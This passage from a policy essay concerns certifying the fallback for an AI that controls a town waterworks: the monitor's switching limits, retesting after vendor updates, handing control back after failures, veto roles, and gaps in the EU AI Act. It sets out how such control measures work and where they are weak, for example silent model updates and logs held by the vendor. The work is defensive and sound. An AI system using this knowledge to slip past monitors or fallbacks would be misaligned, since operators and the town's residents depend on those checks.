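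| Staff cuts | Too few people may be able to take over, or they may take too long | Timed takeovers, and the estimate of how long manual operation can last |

The new filter is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve the AI. If it lets the water in the small tank rise 7 cm a minute instead of 5, the monitor has to switch earlier. The inlet valve still takes four minutes to close, and the inflow during that time averages half its full rate, so the level rises by 4 × 7 × ½ = 14 cm. The new limit is

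10.00 − 0.10 − 0.07 − 0.14 = 9.69 m

Testing the monitor's electronics wouldn't reveal that the old limit of 9.75 m is out of date.

Even a colleague's change of address can affect how much water the reservoir must hold. The waterworks allows 210 minutes for a night takeover, including 180 for a colleague to drive in from home and reach the valves. If that colleague moves half an hour further away, the town uses another half-hour's supply before manual operation begins, so the reservoir's night minimum has to rise from 9.1 to 9.6 hours.

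Widening the AI's permissions can do the most damage for the least effort. Restricting its accounts raised the time between unprotected failures from 8.4 years to nearly 13. A technician can undo that whole gain by giving the AI an administrator's password for a weekend's maintenance and forgetting to cancel it.

Staff can list only the changes they've been told about. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A vendor wouldn't send such a notice for an update it believes harmless, so the waterworks' contract should require notice of every update.

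The waterworks also needs its own way to check whether the model has changed. If the model runs on the plant's server, staff can compute a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes whenever the files do, and compare it with the one recorded at the last test. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, staff can only send it the same recorded situations every night and look for different answers. A hundred situations have a 63% chance of revealing an update that affects one answer in a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but only about a 10% chance if it affects one in a thousand.

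### Re-entry control for an AI

Suppose the vendor offers a version of the AI that can also open and close the tank's inlet valve, to spread the flow more evenly across the filters. In the vendor's announcement this is one new feature among a dozen. But the same valve keeps the tank from overflowing when the monitor takes control away from the AI. Adapted to this case, re-entry control has five steps:

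1. **List the change.** The vendor states in writing what is different about the model, its training data, the commands it can send and the accounts it uses. The plant's control engineer checks the list against the software.
2. **Decide which evidence it voids.** More frequent use will wear the valve, so its closing time is in doubt. So is the evidence that the AI can't keep it open. The tests of the chlorine sensors, the backup power and the night call-out still hold.
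3. **Retest.** With the tank nearly empty, staff have the AI order the valve open while the monitor orders it closed. The valve has to shut within the four minutes that the monitor's limit assumes. They repeat the timing every month until they know how fast it wears.
4. **Sign.** The person who ran the test signs the result, and someone who took no part in the work checks the records.
5. **Restore authority.** The new version takes control only now. Until then the plant keeps the previous version, which can't move the valve.

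If staff discover a silent update, they have no approved version to keep, so the old controllers run the plant and the AI only advises until the five steps are complete. An AI that keeps learning while it works has no fixed version. The simplest solution is to freeze it and let a copy do the learning. Staff can then treat the copy as a new version.

### Giving control back after a failure

When the old controllers have taken over because the AI failed, giving control back is another change to the plant. It needs the same five steps, and people will want to hurry them because the old controllers waste electricity. The waterworks' specification requires those controllers to last 30 days, which the staff could divide like this:

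| Stage | Length | Who controls the plant | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Up to 9 days | Old controllers | The vendor finds the cause and reproduces the failure |
| Advice only | 14 days | Old controllers | Staff compare the AI's proposed settings with the controllers' and with hand-tested samples |
| Daytime control | 7 days | The AI by day, within narrower limits, and the old controllers at night | The AI keeps pressure and chlorine steady with two operators present |

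A quiet fortnight of advice is weak evidence that the AI is reliable again. If it fails twice a year on average and the vendor has fixed nothing, the chance of seeing a failure in 14 days is only

1 − e^(−2 × 14/365) ≈ 0.07

A trial would have to last 18 months to have a 95% chance of including one. The staff will learn more by feeding the repaired AI the readings from the hours before it failed, along with variations on them. If the vendor never finds the cause, the AI shouldn't get its old authority back, however well the trial goes.

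Some faults can't appear while the AI only advises. An AI that overcorrects may look sensible at that stage, because the old controllers keep the plant steady and each suggestion is a reasonable response to it. The plant begins to swing when the AI has to respond to the results of its own actions, which is the reason for the week of daytime control. At each handover, the AI should start from the settings already in use so that the pumps don't suddenly change speed.

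Sharma and Pursiainen place restoring and reconfiguring a service among the decisions that a person should approve before they take effect. Returning control to the AI is such a decision, and at the waterworks it should take two people, the shift supervisor and the control engineer, because restoring the AI wrongly could make people ill. Any operator on duty can remove the AI without a second person's approval, since removing it wrongly only wastes some electricity.

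A drill doesn't need any of this. Nothing about the AI changed during the four hours that the old controllers ran the plant, so the AI can resume control as soon as the staff have checked that every switch is back in position. The same applies if the monitor switched to the old controllers needlessly and an operator knows why.

### The objection that AI changes too often

A vendor that updates its model every month could fairly call this unworkable. If every update required the 14 days of advice and the week of daytime control, the AI would have full control of the plant for about nine days a month.

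But most updates don't need the full procedure, because the waterworks has certified the fallback and the limits on the AI, not the AI itself. An update that only changes how the AI picks settings within those limits doesn't affect the tank's calculation, the valve timings, the old controllers' test records or the night call-out.

The new version can give advice during its trial while the current one stays in control. Staff can then install it during one of the twice-monthly drills, when the old controllers are already running the plant. A routine update therefore takes some engineering time but no extra hours without the AI. Staff can install an urgent security fix at once and leave the old controllers in charge until they have tested it.

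This works only if the limits cover every serious danger. The AI's quality still matters, because a worse AI relies on the fallback more often. Suppose an update raises the AI's failures from two a year to ten. With a fallback that fails independently 1% of the time, the average time between unprotected failures drops from 50 years to 10, even though every certificate is still valid.

The waterworks can guard against this by returning the AI to an advisory role if it fails three times in three months. An AI that averages two failures a year would trigger this rule in only about 1.4% of quarters, while one that averages ten would trigger it in about 46%. The staff would therefore probably catch the less reliable AI within half a year.

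Small updates can also add up. Each new version might save a little more electricity by keeping the reservoir slightly closer to its minimum, until the water is at that minimum every night. No single update would look dangerous, so someone has to review a year's worth together.

The objection is strongest when the fallback is an older model from the same supplier. Each new release brings the end of support for that older model closer, and when support ends, the customer has to certify a new fallback as well as a new AI.

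### Who can say no

Under SUBSAFE, the programme manager delivers the submarine, the technical authority sets the requirements, and the safety office audits everyone. Any of the three can stop a certification. The obvious way to copy this is to give the three roles to the company that runs the plant, the company that supplies the AI, and the regulator.

| SUBSAFE office | Nearest equivalent | Where the comparison breaks |
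|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Manager of the waterworks | Has no approved alternatives to choose from if only one supplier's AI fits the plant |
| Technical authority | AI supplier, which knows the system best | Earns money from the product it would be judging, and may hold the evidence |
| Safety office | Water regulator | Visits perhaps once a year, while the AI changes every month |

The supplier is the worst fit for this role. If the AI underdoses the water one night and the records of what it measured and ordered are on the supplier's computers, the waterworks has to request the evidence from the company most likely to be at fault.

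The EU's AI Act doesn't prevent this. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this July's amendments marked, shows that organisations using high-risk AI systems must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The supplier keeps the logs that it controls. Logs kept for only six months could also be gone before a yearly test finds the fault they would explain.

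The waterworks can avoid depending on the supplier by recording every reading and command itself, on equipment that the AI can't alter. These records will show what the AI did and how quickly the fallback responded, but not why the AI chose a dose. CISA also advises owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose how their AI features work and let the operator decide when to disable them.

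A right to refuse updates is of little use to a plant that can't run without the AI, because the plant has to accept whatever the supplier sends. If a town of 80,000 people rejects an update, a large supplier may stop supporting the old version. The town's strongest argument is that it can run on its old controllers for 30 days while it negotiates or looks for another supplier.

A better division would give the technical authority's job to a control engineer who works for the waterworks but doesn't answer to the manager responsible for its budget. This engineer would decide which evidence a change voids and could refuse any update. The manager could choose only among options the engineer accepts. The supplier would provide evidence and answer questions, without judging the result. The regulator would set the minimum standard, approve changes to the certification boundary, and be able to order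 the AI removed from control.

In a small organisation this independence may be mostly formal, because the engineer and the manager probably work for the same council in the same building. Ten waterworks could instead share one engineer, who would be harder for any single manager to pressure and would see the same supplier's faults at several plants.

### What current rules require

CISA's guidance comes closest to describing a recovery path. It recommends a failsafe that returns every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds at which a plant should stop using the AI. It also recommends that owners' safety and incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance is voluntary, and although it covers testing the AI in some detail, it does not recommend testing the fallback.

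The AI Act is binding, and two of its articles concern recovery. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can override them, or stop them with a button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state here is the AI's, so an AI that halts cleanly while a plant's pumps stay off would arguably comply. Under Article 15, suppliers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make their systems robust, but they don't have to. Suppliers must test the AI against the Act's requirements before selling it, but nobody has to show that a particular plant can run without it.

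Article 26 makes this gap a bigger problem. Operators must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people, and must inform the supplier and the authorities. A waterworks without a working fallback could comply only by cutting off the town's water.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for AI in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that a significant change triggers all the obligations, including a formal assessment. Vendors of older systems therefore have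 a reason to describe every update as minor.

That assessment is the Act's nearest equivalent to recertification, since suppliers must repeat it after any substantial modification. For AI in critical infrastructure, however, the supplier carries it out without an outside body. If a system keeps learning, changes that the supplier specified in advance don't count as substantial. A new filter or the loss of two operators doesn't count either, because the assessment covers only the AI.

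It is also unclear whether the Act will cover the waterworks' AI. The high-risk rules apply to "safety components" in the supply of water and other essential services. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 limit this to operators officially designated as critical entities, and exclude AI that only optimises performance or cost. The guidelines aren't binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI* (2026), expects authorities to use them as a benchmark.

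Under the July amendments, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety now counts as a safety component even if its purpose is optimisation. This makes it harder for a vendor to argue that the waterworks' AI is just a way to save electricity. But an explanatory passage in the same amendments ties a system's safety function to its supplier's stated purpose.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggests another way to avoid the high-risk classification. Its examples exclude an AI that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines, partly because existing safety systems "remain independently operational", and one that forecasts electricity demand, because the core safety functions are separate. A vendor could likewise argue that the waterworks' AI isn't high-risk because the monitor and the old controllers protect the town. The fallback would then exempt the AI from the Act without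 anyone having to prove that the fallback works.

Sector-specific rules may not fill the gap. For AI in machinery, the EU has replaced most of the Act's direct requirements with sector rules that the Commission still has to write. According to the legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these rules must carry over the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Articles 14 and 15. Unless the Commission adds to those requirements, a fallback will be optional for machinery, as it is for waterworks.

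*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of responses to AI failures. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. Those who failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. The registry would help a regulator notice that a hundred plants are counting on the same five emergency crews, but filing a plan does not show that it would work.

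| Rule or proposal | Status | Must anyone show that the fallback works? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary, since December 2025 | No, though owners should have one |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | No, only that people can stop the AI |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The same | No, and a backup plan is optional |
| EU rules for AI in machinery | Not yet written | Probably not, if they only copy the Act |
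| Mengesha's registry | Proposal | No, but participants could lose money if they fail to act |

By contrast, North American grid operators must switch to their backup control centres once a year. Voluntary technical standards are also moving towards such tests. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a 2024 specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that emphasises transferring control from an AI and verifying that people can control it.

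### Whether certification should be compulsory

The case for compulsion starts from a mismatch between who pays and who benefits. A waterworks that maintains old controllers, trains extra staff and keeps more water in reserve bears the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have fallen ill and will never know it. Mengesha argues that this mismatch leads companies to invest too little in resilience and to resist costly measures unless the same rules bind their competitors. A waterworks has few competitors, but its AI supplier has many, and a supplier that spends money helping customers manage without its product may lose sales to one that doesn't.

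Dobbe adds a reason to aim the rules at the fallback. People should expect AI models to fail, so scrutiny should focus on whether the fail-safe measures work. An inspector can time a valve or watch a switchover without understanding the model.

The best argument on the other side is the recent experience of the EU, which wrote detailed requirements for high-risk AI before the technical standards for meeting them existed. EU lawmakers now acknowledge that delays in preparing standards and national assessment arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. More than 110 European businesses and other groups lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission's draft guidelines came out more than three months late.

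Compulsory certification could also become a paper exercise, or delay an AI that is safer than the system it would replace. And much of the cost is the same for a small town as for a large one. Suppose certification costs €150,000 a year, including the engineer's time, the audits, the extra drills and the new equipment. Suppose also that it makes the waterworks give its old controllers their own chlorine sensor and restrict the AI's accounts. Unprotected failures would fall from about 0.218 to 0.079 a year. Certification then pays for itself if the average failure would do more than this much harm:

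€150,000 ÷ (0.218 − 0.079) ≈ €1.1 million

| Population served | Cost per person per year | Harm per person at which certification breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | €1.90 | €13 |
| 5,000 | €30 | €216 |

In the larger town, a few days of boiling water could cost households and businesses €13 per person, and an outbreak of disease would cost far more. In the smaller town, certification would be worthwhile only if failures were usually serious. The figures are invented, but the difference between the towns would remain for any cost that doesn't shrink with the population.

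On balance, certification of the recovery path should be compulsory where an AI directly controls an operation whose failure could harm many people before anyone could replace it. The EU's difficulties are mostly about how to assess the AI, so they are a weaker objection to testing the fallback. A regulator can ask a plant to demonstrate that it runs without machine learning before there is a standard for assessing machine learning.

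The first requirement could be that each plant switch to its old controllers once a year, on backup power and in front of a witness. If a plant failed or missed the test, its AI would be limited to giving advice. That penalty would be safe only once the old controllers were working or under urgent repair. Small towns could share an engineer and an audit team. Those that still found the cost too high could let their old controllers run the plant and keep the AI as an adviser.
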